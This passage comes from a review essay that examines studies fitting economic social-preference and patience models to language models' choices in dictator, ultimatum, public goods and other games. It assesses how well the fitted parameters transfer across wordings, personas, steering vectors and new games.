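The finding about being ahead is more secure. If α cannot be negative, the reported estimates imply a β of at least 0.70 for each of the eight models other than Gemma 3 and Maverick. Nunnari and Pozzi's (2022) meta-analysis of experiments with people found an average β of 0.290 and an average α of 0.426. Cook and colleagues quote human values equivalent to 0.42 for being ahead and 0.49 for being behind. They may have swapped the labels, because 0.42 looks like the meta-analysis's figure for being behind. The eight models' β is higher than either human figure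 for being ahead, provided their offers reflect inequality aversion.

Cook and colleagues do not use the fitted parameters to predict choices in another game. An easy test would be to give the models the option of throwing away a dollar just to reduce their lead over another player. A Fehr–Schmidt player would do this if her β were above 1, as eight of the nine estimates are. Mistral v0.3 should throw away the dollar if its β is 1.81 and keep it if its β is 0.85, a value that fits its offers equally well.

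### The same payoffs in other words

Cook and colleagues then hid the social side of the task. In one prompt, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer an institutional buyer a discount. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives the reduced price; otherwise, she sells at the full market price. The discount corresponds to the offer, and the selfish choice is again zero, which both Llama 4 models now chose.

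Other disguises had less uniform effects. When the user asked what discount to give an acquaintance who wanted to buy some yen, Phi 4 still suggested 53%, but it advised a landlord to cut the rent by only 16%. OLMo 2's suggestion fell from 53% in the adviser version of the plain game to 39% for the yen and 22% for the rent. Gemma 3's rose from zero to 13% for the rent.

The parameters fitted to the plain game would predict discounts near half for most of these models, which in many cases would be far off. The reason is less clear. Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly by making the models less likely to draw on what they learned about dictator and ultimatum experiments. But currency traders do not normally give away half their position, and a model may have learned this too. It may also not compare a trader's proceeds with an institution's gain, in which case inequality aversion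 would not affect its choice. People also give less as social distance grows, so some decline does not show that a model's preference is especially artificial.

Asking the models to adopt a persona had much less effect. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional personas that differed in age, job and education. Differences between the personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for every other model they tested.

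A control vector steers a model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. To make one, Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of currency-trading prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations during a new task pushes the model toward one description or the other.

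They then applied the vector to the plain dictator game. Steering toward self-interest moved offers toward zero, and steering toward fairness moved them toward half. Even Gemma 3 made equal offers, but only under very strong steering. The shifts were mostly small on the currency prompts used to derive the vector.

This is the closest Cook and colleagues come to a held-out test of social preference, because the vector came from one wording and worked in another. But the rules and payoffs stayed the same, and the prediction covered only the direction of the change, not its size. The vector may also act much like an instruction to be fair. An ultimatum game would be more informative. If the vector generally strengthens inequality aversion, the steered model should also reject more low offers, even though rejecting them lowers its own payoff. If the vector only makes the model more generous,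 rejections need not increase.

### Job search and patience

In the job-search task, the model plays an unemployed worker who receives a fixed daily benefit and one wage offer a day. A worker who accepts an offer earns that wage every day from then on, with a small daily chance of dying. A patient worker holds out for a high wage. Cook and colleagues looked for the wage at which each model switched from rejecting to accepting, and calculated the discount factor that would justify switching there. A discount factor of 0.5 means that a dollar tomorrow is worth 50 cents today.

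Gemma 3 had a clear switching point nearly every time, while Mistral v0.3 accepted almost anything. The average discount factors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, far from the usual human estimates. They also depended heavily on the wording. Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor was 0.46 higher in the job-search version than in a version about selling a financial asset, while Phi 4's was 0.38 lower.

Steering was unreliable. A control vector for risk tolerance moved Phi 4's discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3. Personas, which had strongly changed Gemma 3's offers in the dictator game, explained only about 1% of the variation in this task. Cook and colleagues suggest that preferences become less coherent and harder to steer as tasks grow more complex. That may be right, but the motive changed along with the complexity, and this task involves nobody else's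 payoff, so it cannot show that social preferences break down in complex settings.

| Comparison | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pots of different sizes | Scale of the payoffs | Consistency within the original task |
| Model and human estimates | Who decides | Resemblance to people |
| Currency, yen and rent prompts | Wording and setting | A reworded version of the same task |
| Currency vector used in the plain game | Wording | Steering of social preference on a held-out wording, in direction only |
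| Job search | Rules and motive | Patience, a different preference |

### Stakes and opponents

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026, Becker Friedman Institute) gives more reason to doubt that one α and one β can describe a model. Araujo and Uhlig tested six models in an ultimatum game with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human, and the opponent was either a human or another AI. They asked for 50 answers in each combination and discarded incomplete or inconsistent ones.

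| Model | Average offer | Change in offer per tenfold increase in stakes (percentage points) | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.3 (not significant) | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | −5.1 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 | 36.3% |

Offers differ widely between situations, which the averages don't show. According to Araujo and Uhlig's regression, DeepSeek, when playing for itself, offers another AI 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000, and offers a human 50% at every stake. A Fehr–Schmidt proposer with β above 0.5 would offer half in all of these cases. With a lower β, the offer depends on what the proposer expects the responder to accept, so beliefs about the responder could explain part of the pattern.

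Gemma 3 would need odd beliefs about what other AIs will accept to explain its offers. It offers another AI 50% of $10, although it would accept 19% as the responder. It offers 5% of $10,000, although it would demand 16% as the responder. Its zero offers in Cook and colleagues' game imply a β below 0.5, and a proposer with such a β should offer roughly what it thinks the responder will accept. If Gemma 3 expected other AIs to act as it does, it would be offering far too much at low stakes and too little at high ones. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts and Araujo and Uhlig ran a compressed version of the model.

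The average offers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B exceed half, which no permitted α and β in the Fehr–Schmidt model can explain. A Fehr–Schmidt responder always accepts half, so offering more only reduces the proposer's payoff and leaves her with less than the responder. The reasons in these models' responses mostly concern the risk of rejection. One Mistral response suggested keeping $1 and giving away $9 so that an AI responder would be sure to accept. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful assistants contributes to these high offers, but they did not compare models before and after that training.

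They describe the models' behaviour as highly predictable once the stake and the players are known. Their fullest regression explains 94% of the variation in DeepSeek's offers and 14% in Mistral's, but they fitted it to those same offers. Fitting it only to the smaller stakes and then predicting the offers in the $10,000 games would test it on new payoffs.

### Estimates at the edge of the allowed range

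Before using fitted parameters for prediction, a researcher should check whether they lie at the limits of the search. Suppose a responder rejects every offer below half. A higher α always fits her choices at least as well as a lower one, so the search returns whatever maximum the researcher has set, whether 5 or 50. The researcher can then conclude only that α is large.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied joint decisions under risk in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* They assigned personas with different attitudes to risk to 800 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. In each round, agents chose among nine numbered foraging locations, where a higher number meant more reward and more danger from a predator. Each agent played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner. When paired, the two agents went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result equally.

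The fitted model has four parameters: attitude to risk, learning rate, how far a lesson about one location spreads to others, and a social weight on the location the agent expects its partner to choose. Risk attitude could range from 0 to 1.5, and the estimate was at the upper limit for 29.1% of the agents, compared with 4.7% of the 764 people who had played the same game. This range was therefore too narrow for many of the agents, though it was wide enough for nearly all the people. The learning rate was at its maximum of 1 for 32.2% of agents and 20.8% of people.

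One likely cause is that Okada and colleagues fixed the choice noise at the same value for every agent. If an agent chooses more consistently than this value allows, the search can push other parameters to extremes to compensate. An agent's choices may also vary too little to identify its parameters. In a preliminary test, agents with the two most cautious personas never left location 1, and the procedure returned exactly zero for risk attitude, learning rate and spread. Okada and colleagues dropped those personas.

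The social weight, which could range from −1 to 1, averaged 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people. It was exactly zero for 17.1% of agents and 4.6% of people. The search estimates all four parameters together, so an error in risk attitude can also distort the social weight. A limit on a parameter's range matters more when the payoffs change, because risk attitudes of 1.5 and 3 might fit the old choices about equally well but predict quite different choices in the new task. Okada and colleagues chose between models by how well they fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, and did not test them on held-out choices.

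Agents and people both moved toward their partners on average. People also responded to their partner's latest move, but the agents showed no detectable response to it. Even a well-estimated social weight would not capture this difference.

### Predicting behaviour for regulation

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, want regulators to rely on this kind of estimation. An accredited evaluator would have a model play standard games, estimate its utility function from its choices and beliefs, and use that function to predict its choices under new payoffs. Developers could also generate training examples from a chosen utility function and fine-tune the model on them. The evaluator would then test the model in simulated markets and institutions before certifying it. A developer whose model passed could receive some legal protection if the model later caused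 harm, or insurers could require the certificate.

A utility function improves on a list of approved answers because it makes predictions for cases nobody has tried. Chen and colleagues accept that a low-dimensional model can summarise almost any set of choices, so they require it to predict choices beyond the games used to estimate it. A certificate would cover a particular model version, system prompt, set of tools and domain, and would lapse if any of these changed.

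Chen and colleagues' evidence comes from GPT-4o, for which they estimate β at 0.67, α at 0.18 and κ near zero. They also report that fine-tuning on examples from a chosen utility function changed the model's behaviour on safety benchmarks, in moral dilemmas and in simulated price setting. This is evidence that training in a few games can affect behaviour elsewhere, but it does not test the central claim, because α and β can predict choices between payoffs but not a score for resisting jailbreaks. They say that much work remains on whether the results carry over to other domains.

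They also found that GPT-4o's choices hardly respond to payoffs, so a rule such as "always cooperate" might predict those choices as well as a utility function would. The proposal therefore requires comparing the two on payoffs not used to fit the function. The existing data would allow this, because GPT-4o played each game with six sets of payoffs. A researcher could fit the function on five and predict the choices on the sixth. The evaluator would also have to vary the wording, the stakes and the identity of the other player, because each of these has moved some model's offer from about half to almost nothing.

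## Preferences inferred in one social dilemma and used to predict another

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted a model of preferences and decision errors to language models' play in one social dilemma, a game in which individual and group interests conflict, and used it to predict play in two others with different rules. The studies in the previous section estimated language models' preferences but did not use them to make this kind of prediction. Abels and colleagues also checked whether standard elicitation tasks, which are much simpler to run, predict the same play.

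### Three dilemmas with the same kinds of outcome

In each game, a language model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner. Each round, both players receive 10 tokens and simultaneously choose a number from 0 to 10.

- *Public goods game.* The number is a contribution. Here a contributed token can return a different amount to the contributor than to the partner.
- *Collective-risk dilemma.* Contributions prevent a loss. If the two players together contribute less than a threshold of 5, 10 or 15 tokens, each may lose a stated share of what they kept. If a shortfall brings a 50% chance of losing everything, a selfish player covers a gap of 4 tokens but not one of 6.
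- *Common-pool resource dilemma.* The number is effort spent on taking from a shared stock. Each unit of effort lowers the return on all the others. The stock grows back up to a limit, but it collapses for good if the players take too much.

Choices also change an environmental score that players see but that never adds to their earnings. In some versions of the public goods game, contributing helps the partner but harms the environment.

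The model's prompt includes the rule the partner follows. Some partners always choose the same number, some copy the model's previous choice, and some punish a low contribution for one round. Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios per game, varying the partner's rule, the number of rounds, the stakes and any initial gap in earnings.

The experiment used three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played under 24 personas, which are short descriptions of what to care about, and in a control condition without a persona. A persona may value money, a smaller or larger payoff gap, the environment, or an equal mix of these. Personas that value money come in three versions, which count only their own payoff, only the partner's, or both equally. One persona is indifferent to money, payoff gaps and the environment. Each combination of model, persona and game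 provides up to 1,400 episodes, because 100 scenarios were played ten times and the other 400 once.

The same models and personas also completed 15 elicitation tasks with 220 menus of options. In six tasks, the model divides money between itself and a passive recipient. These include the SVO sliders and the dictator choices that Bruhin and colleagues used. In the other nine, the model weighs money against an environmental benefit, such as a donation or the retirement of EU emission permits.

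### From values to choices

Abels and colleagues call their method the Preference-Behavior Model (PBM). It starts with a utility function, written here in simpler notation:

$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\left\{ w_M\left[(1-a)X + aY\right] - w_Q\,|X-Y| + w_E E \right\}, \qquad w_M + |w_Q| + w_E = 1$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the total earnings of the agent and its partner, and $E$ is the environmental score. The material weight $w_M$ measures how much money matters to the agent, and $a$, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of that weight given to the partner's earnings. The inequality weight $w_Q$ is positive for an agent that dislikes payoff gaps and negative for one that likes them. $w_E$ is the environmental weight.

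Without the environmental term, this is the Charness–Rabin function without reciprocity, so it cannot represent repaying kindness or unkindness for its own sake, even though some of the scripted partners reward and punish. In Fehr–Schmidt terms, α equals $w_Q/w_M - a$ and β equals $w_Q/w_M + a$. Since $a$ cannot be negative, α cannot exceed β, and the function cannot describe someone who minds being behind more than being ahead.

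Five further parameters describe how the agent turns these values into choices:

1. *Discounting.* The agent works out how the game will continue under the partner's rule, and applies a discount factor δ to utility from later rounds.
2. *One-step planning.* With probability ω, the agent ignores later rounds altogether.
3. *Choice noise.* Choices follow the logit rule. Abels and colleagues report decision precision, the inverse of λ.
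4. *Repetition.* A bias makes the agent more likely to repeat its previous choice, or less likely if the bias is negative.
5. *Lapses.* With probability ε, the agent picks one of the eleven numbers at random.

The probability of choosing a number is then

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}} + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}\right] + \frac{\varepsilon}{11}$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$ are its probabilities under full and one-step planning. If full planning gives a contribution of 4 a probability of 0.30, one-step planning gives it 0.05, ω is 0.2 and ε is 0.11, the model predicts that contribution 23% of the time.

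Abels and colleagues estimate all these parameters together with Bayesian inference. They start with prior probabilities that favour patient, farsighted and consistent play, then give more weight to parameter values that make the observed choices likely. This gives a range of plausible combinations rather than a single best one. If either selfishness or shortsightedness could explain an agent's choices, the estimate of its altruism becomes less certain.

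### How short planning can look like selfishness

Suppose a shared resource lasts two rounds. Taking heavily in the first round earns the agent 3 extra tokens but costs each player 2 tokens in the second. Over both rounds, the agent gains 1 token and the partner loses 2. If the agent cares only about the tokens each player receives, with weight *a* on the partner's and 1 − *a* on its own, taking heavily is worth (1 − *a*) − 2*a*, or 1 − 3*a*. A farsighted agent therefore takes heavily only if *a* is below 1/3.

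Now suppose the agent gives both payoffs equal weight (*a* = 0.5) but looks only one round ahead. It sees 3 extra tokens for itself and no loss for anyone, so it takes heavily. A researcher whose model assumes full planning would conclude that *a* is below 1/3 and that the agent is fairly selfish.

This choice fits both explanations, but a choice in the last round can distinguish between them. An agent that can give up 1 token in that round to give its partner 2 will do so if *a* is 0.5 and refuse if *a* is below 1/3. An agent that takes heavily early on but is generous at the end is probably shortsighted. The scenarios differ in length partly to create such contrasts.

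The error can also go the other way. For example, each token contributed in a public goods game might return 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner might copy the agent's last choice. A selfish agent that plans ahead would contribute in the first round, because it loses 0.4 per token now and gains 0.8 later. A researcher who assumed one-step planning would wrongly infer that *a* is above 1/3.

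Estimating preferences and planning together reduces both errors, but only if the model includes the kinds of planning mistake the agent makes. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a unique split between preferences and planning, and there is a general proof that no amount of behaviour can provide one without further assumptions. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) raises the related concern that models based only on hypotheses about human play may miss features of how language models play. This concern could also apply to the PBM, because its five mechanisms are all hand-picked.

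### New scenarios in the same game

The study contains four tests, which differ in what Abels and colleagues fitted and what they carried over.

| Test | Preference weights | Decision parameters |
|---|---|---|
| New scenarios in the same game | Fitted to other scenarios of that game | Fitted to those same scenarios |
| New game | Carried over | Carried over |
| Elicitation tasks to games | Carried over | Noise and lapses carried over; the rest left out |
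| Agreement with personas | Fitted, then compared with the instructions | Fitted |

For the first test, they divided each game's scenarios into four parts, fitted the PBM to three and predicted choices in the fourth. They kept all rounds and repetitions of a scenario in the same part, along with any scenarios that differed only in their environmental stakes, so the PBM was tested on payoffs it had not been fitted to.

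The simplest benchmark is an agent that follows its persona perfectly. It uses the weights the persona describes, plans to the end of the game, and almost always takes the best action. The PBM generally predicted the observed choices better than this benchmark, both in how often its most likely choice was correct and in how much probability it gave to the observed choices.

The improvement in probability means little, because the benchmark assigns almost no probability to choices that don't maximize utility. For example, in a one-round public goods game that returns 0.6 per token, a selfish persona lowers its utility by 0.04 if it contributes one token instead of none. With the benchmark's λ of 0.0001, that choice has a probability of about $e^{-400}$. If the agent contributed one token in only 1% of such decisions, the average penalty (the negative log-likelihood) would be about 4 per decision,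 worse than the 2.4 from guessing at random among the eleven numbers.

A fairer benchmark keeps the persona's weights but fits all five decision parameters to the training scenarios. The PBM's advantage over this benchmark was smaller, but still significant on every measure in all three games. This is the study's best evidence that the fitted weights predict choices better than the written instructions do, because both versions allow for the same decision errors. Fitting the weights while assuming nearly perfect decisions also predicted worse than fitting both the weights and the decision parameters. Abels and colleagues show these gains in charts without listing the scores. None of the four benchmarks predicts from a simple habit, such as always choosing the number that the persona chose most often in training.

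### From one game to another

To test transfer, Abels and colleagues kept the weights and decision parameters fitted in one game and recalculated only the value of each action under the new game's rules. They again used the agent that follows its persona almost perfectly as the benchmark.

| Fitted in | Used to predict | Accuracy compared with the benchmark | Predicted outcomes compared with the benchmark |
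|---|---|---|---|
| Collective risk | Public goods | Higher for all three models | Closer for all three |
| Common pool | Public goods | Slightly lower for Muse, higher for the others | Less close for all three |
| Public goods | Collective risk | Higher for all three models | Varied |
| Common pool | Collective risk | Higher for all three models | Varied |
| Public goods | Common pool | Slightly lower for Qwen, higher for the others | Varied |
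| Collective risk | Common pool | Slightly lower for Qwen, higher for the others | Closer for all three |

Accuracy is the share of decisions in which the most likely choice was the observed one. The last column compares total payoffs, inequality and environmental effects. The transferred model also assigned the observed choices a higher probability than the benchmark did in every case, but the benchmark is as easy to beat on that measure as before. The collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions for both other games. Abels and colleagues suggest this is because contributing in it has an immediate personal cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool game.

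The gains in accuracy are more persuasive, because making a planner's choices noisier does not change which action it ranks first. But the transferred model also includes planning and repetition parameters, which can change the ranking. A useful benchmark would keep the persona's intended weights and transfer only the decision parameters. If it predicted equally well, the inferred preferences would not improve predictions in the new game beyond what the persona's instructions already provide.

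There is some evidence that the estimated weights would add information. Across personas, the weights estimated in one game correlated with those estimated in another about as strongly as the intended weights did, and usually more strongly for inequality. Models that depart from their instructions in one game therefore tend to depart in a similar direction in others, though Muse does so less consistently.

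These correlations are not comparable with the 0.34 that Blanco and colleagues found between people's β and their behaviour in another game, because nobody had told those people what to value. The agents' personas include one that cares only about equality and one that cares only about its own money, so an agent that follows instructions at all will produce high correlations.

### From elicitation tasks to games

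Without a persona, the preferences inferred for the same language models differed greatly between the elicitation tasks and the games. In the elicitation tasks, all three models gave their own and the other person's money roughly equal weight, with *a* near 0.5, but in all three games *a* was close to zero. The environmental weight was high in the elicitation tasks and much lower in the games, falling close to zero for every model in the common-pool game. The inequality weight was near zero in both settings.

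Such a gap can reverse a prediction. When a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, an agent that cares only about money should contribute everything in a one-round game if *a* = 0.5 and nothing if *a* = 0.

Abels and colleagues therefore used the parameters from the elicitation tasks to predict choices in the final round of each game, where poor planning cannot explain a failed prediction because there are no later rounds to plan for. The models earned more for themselves than predicted in all nine combinations of model and game. The gap was particularly large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the benefit and left their partners with little.

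A change in preferences is one possible explanation. The tasks also differ in other ways:

- The elicitation tasks describe a passive recipient, while the games describe a partner that follows a mechanical rule. A language model may care about a person's payoff without caring about a script's.
- The environmental benefit in the elicitation tasks goes to a stated cause or retires real emission permits. In the games, it is a score in "experimental units". The two environmental weights may therefore measure concern for different things.
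- Abels and colleagues report that the models used low reasoning effort in the elicitation tasks, but do not give a setting for the games. More or less reasoning could also change how generous a model is.

The gap fits Blanco and colleagues' suspicion that people's β also depends on whether the other player can respond. Whatever the cause, a developer who wants to predict how these models play should not rely on elicitation tasks alone.

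### Agreement with the personas

When the prompt included a persona, the estimated weights followed the instructions quite closely. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. Across the games, it was 0.92 for Gemma, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.85 for Muse.

| Weight | Intended | Average estimate in games | Average estimate in elicitation tasks |
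|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism (*a*) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism (*a*) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Material | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Material | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environmental | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The weights estimated from the games matched the intended weights well for personas at the extremes, but not for those in the middle. Personas with an intended material weight of 0.33 had almost the same average estimate as those with 0.5. The purely environmental persona had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

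That figure may be low partly because the stock has a limit. If it starts full at 25 units and grows by 10, the players can take up to 10 without leaving it below 25. An agent that cares only about the environment has no reason to prefer one level of effort over another in that range. If the language model then chooses the level that earns the most money, the PBM has to give money some weight, even if the language model uses money only to break ties.

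A parameter-recovery check on simulated agents with known weights could help settle this, but Abels and colleagues report none. The personas can't replace this check because nobody knows what weights a written instruction produces in a language model. When an intended weight of 0.33 is estimated at 0.47, the model may have followed its instructions loosely, or the estimate may be wrong. The researchers checked that their Bayesian sampling settled on stable estimates, but these can still be biased.

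### Is it the preference or the prompt?

Abels and colleagues conclude that the inferred preferences capture "meaningful aspects of LLM decision-making" that elicitation tasks may miss. The evidence supports this in a limited sense. The fitted weights improved predictions for new scenarios even when the benchmark allowed for the same kinds of mistake, and some departures from the instructions recurred across games.

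The persona prompt is present in every game. A language model told to care only about the environment receives that instruction again at the start of each episode. Successful transfer may therefore show that the model interprets the instruction consistently, rather than that it has a preference of its own. The control condition would test this better, but Abels and colleagues left it out of the transfer results because it has no intended weights to use as a benchmark. They could have used pure self-interest as the benchmark, which is close to what the control estimates imply.

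Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, provide evidence that a model can follow a described social preference without having a stable one of its own. They studied a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take 75% of a growing pot. They gave eight language models Social Value Orientation (SVO) profiles from people who had played it. The more prosocial the profile, the less often the models ended the game early. In a version where the last player to pass triggers an equal split, the average gap between the models' and people's probabilities of stopping fell from 0.46 to 0.28 with the profiles. Without a profile, the models' own SVO scores changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. Saponara and colleagues credit the improvement to the models'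 ability to translate a described preference into matching choices.

This may be enough for someone who delegates decisions to a prompted agent. She needs the agent to apply her stated priorities in new situations, and may not care whether it would have any priorities without her prompt. But not knowing whether it would is a serious gap in the evidence for a claim about what the language model itself values.

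Apart from the prompt, the games also share a two-player format, 10 tokens per round, choices from 0 to 10 and partners that follow similar rules. All describe the choice in terms of a community contribution or a community resource. A habit such as "choose a high number" could carry over from the public goods game to the collective-risk dilemma, because high numbers mean giving more in both. It would be less useful in the common-pool game, where high numbers mean taking more. Every drop in accuracy in the transfer table involves the common-pool game. Most transfers to or from that game still improved accuracy, though, so such a habit cannot explain all of the results.

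The shared descriptions matter because language models can respond strongly to them. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three larger models always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer without reasoning first, and links this cooperation to the game's presentation rather than its payoffs. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), changing the prompt's language from English to Vietnamese lowered cooperation by up to 29 percentage points. Abels and colleagues used one description per game and one wording per persona. Rewriting one game as a business decision with the same payoffs would show how much of the transfer depends on the description.

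### Beliefs about other players

The games also differ from most real interactions in that the prompt states the partner's rule, so the language model does not have to predict what the partner will do. With an unknown partner, the PBM could easily misclassify low expectations of the partner as selfishness.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that language models hardly revise their expectations of other players as a game goes on. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses without strategy, a level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. A static player keeps the same level throughout. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game with groups of four. People playing this game reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens per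 round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round.

Teo also told the models what the others would contribute and asked how much they would contribute in response. For every extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model added 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate conditionally. He concludes that the model can respond to others' contributions but does not update its responses during play.

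Flat contributions do not prove that agents ignore what others contribute. Suppose each agent contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average. A group that starts at 10 stays at 10, and a group that starts at 8 slowly rises towards 10, even though every agent is responding to the others. Human groups often include some free riders, who pull down the others' contributions, whereas in a group of identical agents either all free ride or none do.

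Teo's evidence from the end of the game is stronger. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game could continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed length. If it cooperated to gain from later rounds, it should have contributed less in a final round. But when the prompt announced the final round, its contribution stayed the same at four of the five sampling temperatures (which control how random its answers are). Teo attributes this to the model recognising the type of game and retrieving a suitable level of cooperation, without working through the rounds.

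If this is right, a fitted preference could transfer between games only because the model responds to them as the same type of game. The PBM might then record a constant contribution as altruism or as a tendency to repeat choices. But Teo's study is a working draft on one older model family, and he notes that larger models defect in the last round of finite games. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, also found that models trained to reason before answering showed much deeper strategic reasoning than standard ones. The newer models that Abels and colleagues tested may therefore plan more than Teo's did.

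A transfer test with unknown partners would need to measure beliefs as well as choices. The researcher could ask the language model to predict the partner's next choice in each round, then use that prediction in place of the partner's stated rule when calculating the value of each action. This would help distinguish an agent that gives nothing even though it predicts a generous partner from one that gives nothing because it predicts that the partner will give nothing.

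## Prompts fitted to human choices and tested on new games

While Abels and colleagues fitted a utility function to language models' behavior, Manning and Horton fitted GPT-4o's instructions to human behavior in one set of games, then used the same instructions to predict human choices in other games.

Manning and Horton add a second dataset because a random split of one game's data cannot expose an instruction that fits for the wrong reason. In their example, an instruction to pick random numbers between 6 and 9 fits the data from a $20 dictator game. If people in a $5 game offer $1 or $2, that instruction fails, while "You are self-interested but fair" may well fit both games.

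A second dictator game does not rule out every bad instruction, though. "Offer a third of the pot" gives $6.67 and $1.67, so it passes too. The target game in this example is a public goods game, in which three people with $5 each contribute to a pot that the experimenter triples and divides equally. Each dollar contributed returns a dollar to the contributor and gives a dollar to each of the others. A self-interested but fair person could contribute all $5 at no cost to herself, whereas someone following the rule of thumb would contribute $1.67. Only data from a game with different rules could separate these two instructions in advance.

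Manning and Horton also restrict the search to instructions that describe a motive or a way of reasoning taken from economic theory. A huge number of prompts would make a model answer with numbers between 6 and 9, so an unrestricted search could keep finding prompts that fit the first game but fail in the second.

### Three agents and nine numbers

To study social preferences, Manning and Horton used six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games. In a typical game, player B chooses between 400 for A and 600 for herself, or 700 for A and 300 for herself. They first had GPT-4o make each choice 1,000 times without further instructions. It strongly favoured the second option in nearly every game, while people were divided in all but one. Its choice shares differed from the human ones by an average of 42 percentage points (an MAE of 0.42).

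They then set up three agents, each a copy of GPT-4o with its own levels of efficiency concern, self-interest and inequity aversion on a scale from 1 to 10. An efficiency level of 10 means that the agent should strongly prioritise the combined payoff, and a level of 1 means that it should not care. To choose the nine numbers, they used Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses the errors of the combinations tried so far to decide which one to try next. They started with five random combinations and tried 15 more. The best was:

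| Agent | Efficiency | Self-interest | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

In equal proportions, these three agents brought the MAE down to 0.20.

The numbers are much harder to interpret than α and β, although they look like estimated preferences. Agent 1 is told to give top priority to both its own payoff and equality, but the prompt does not specify how much of one it should give up for the other. The only way to find out what trade-off GPT-4o makes is to run it. The search also tried only 20 of the more than 160 million possible combinations of three agents, so quite different numbers might fit equally well. The table therefore does not show that there are three types of people, like the types that Bruhin and colleagues found in Zurich.

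The fit was rather poor, even though having nine adjustable numbers for six choice shares would normally make overfitting easy. Probably the search was too short, or GPT-4o doesn't respond finely enough to the numbers. Having only three agents may have contributed, but it can't explain all of the error. If each agent always gives the same answer in a given game, the three can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 or 100%. One of these is always within 17 points of the human share, and the average error was 20 points.

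### From dictator games to two-stage games

The first held-out test used 20 other games from Charness and Rabin's experiments. Player A either takes a fixed allocation or lets B choose between two others, and B chooses without knowing what A did. Manning and Horton kept the nine numbers unchanged.

| Test | Untuned GPT-4o | Tuned agents | Guessing 50% every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games (used for fitting) | 0.42 | 0.20 | – |
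| Player A in 20 two-stage games | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Player B in 20 two-stage games | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Eight new three-player games | 0.259 | 0.206 | – |

The last column, calculated from the human choice shares, shows the error from guessing an even split in every game. For player A, this guess is much more accurate than untuned GPT-4o. Most of the fall in error from 0.52 to 0.17 therefore comes from removing a peculiarity of GPT-4o, and the tuned agents beat the even guess by only four points.

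The result for B is more impressive. The tuned agents have an MAE of 0.15. Predicting that every B takes the larger amount for herself, with an even split for ties, gives 0.26, hardly better than guessing 50%. Predicting that three quarters of Bs take the larger amount would give 0.19, but one would have to see the data to pick that fraction. The tuned agents seem to have captured something about when people will sacrifice money. It also helps that B doesn't have to guess what A will do. A's choice depends on what she expects B to do, and none of the three traits describes expectations.

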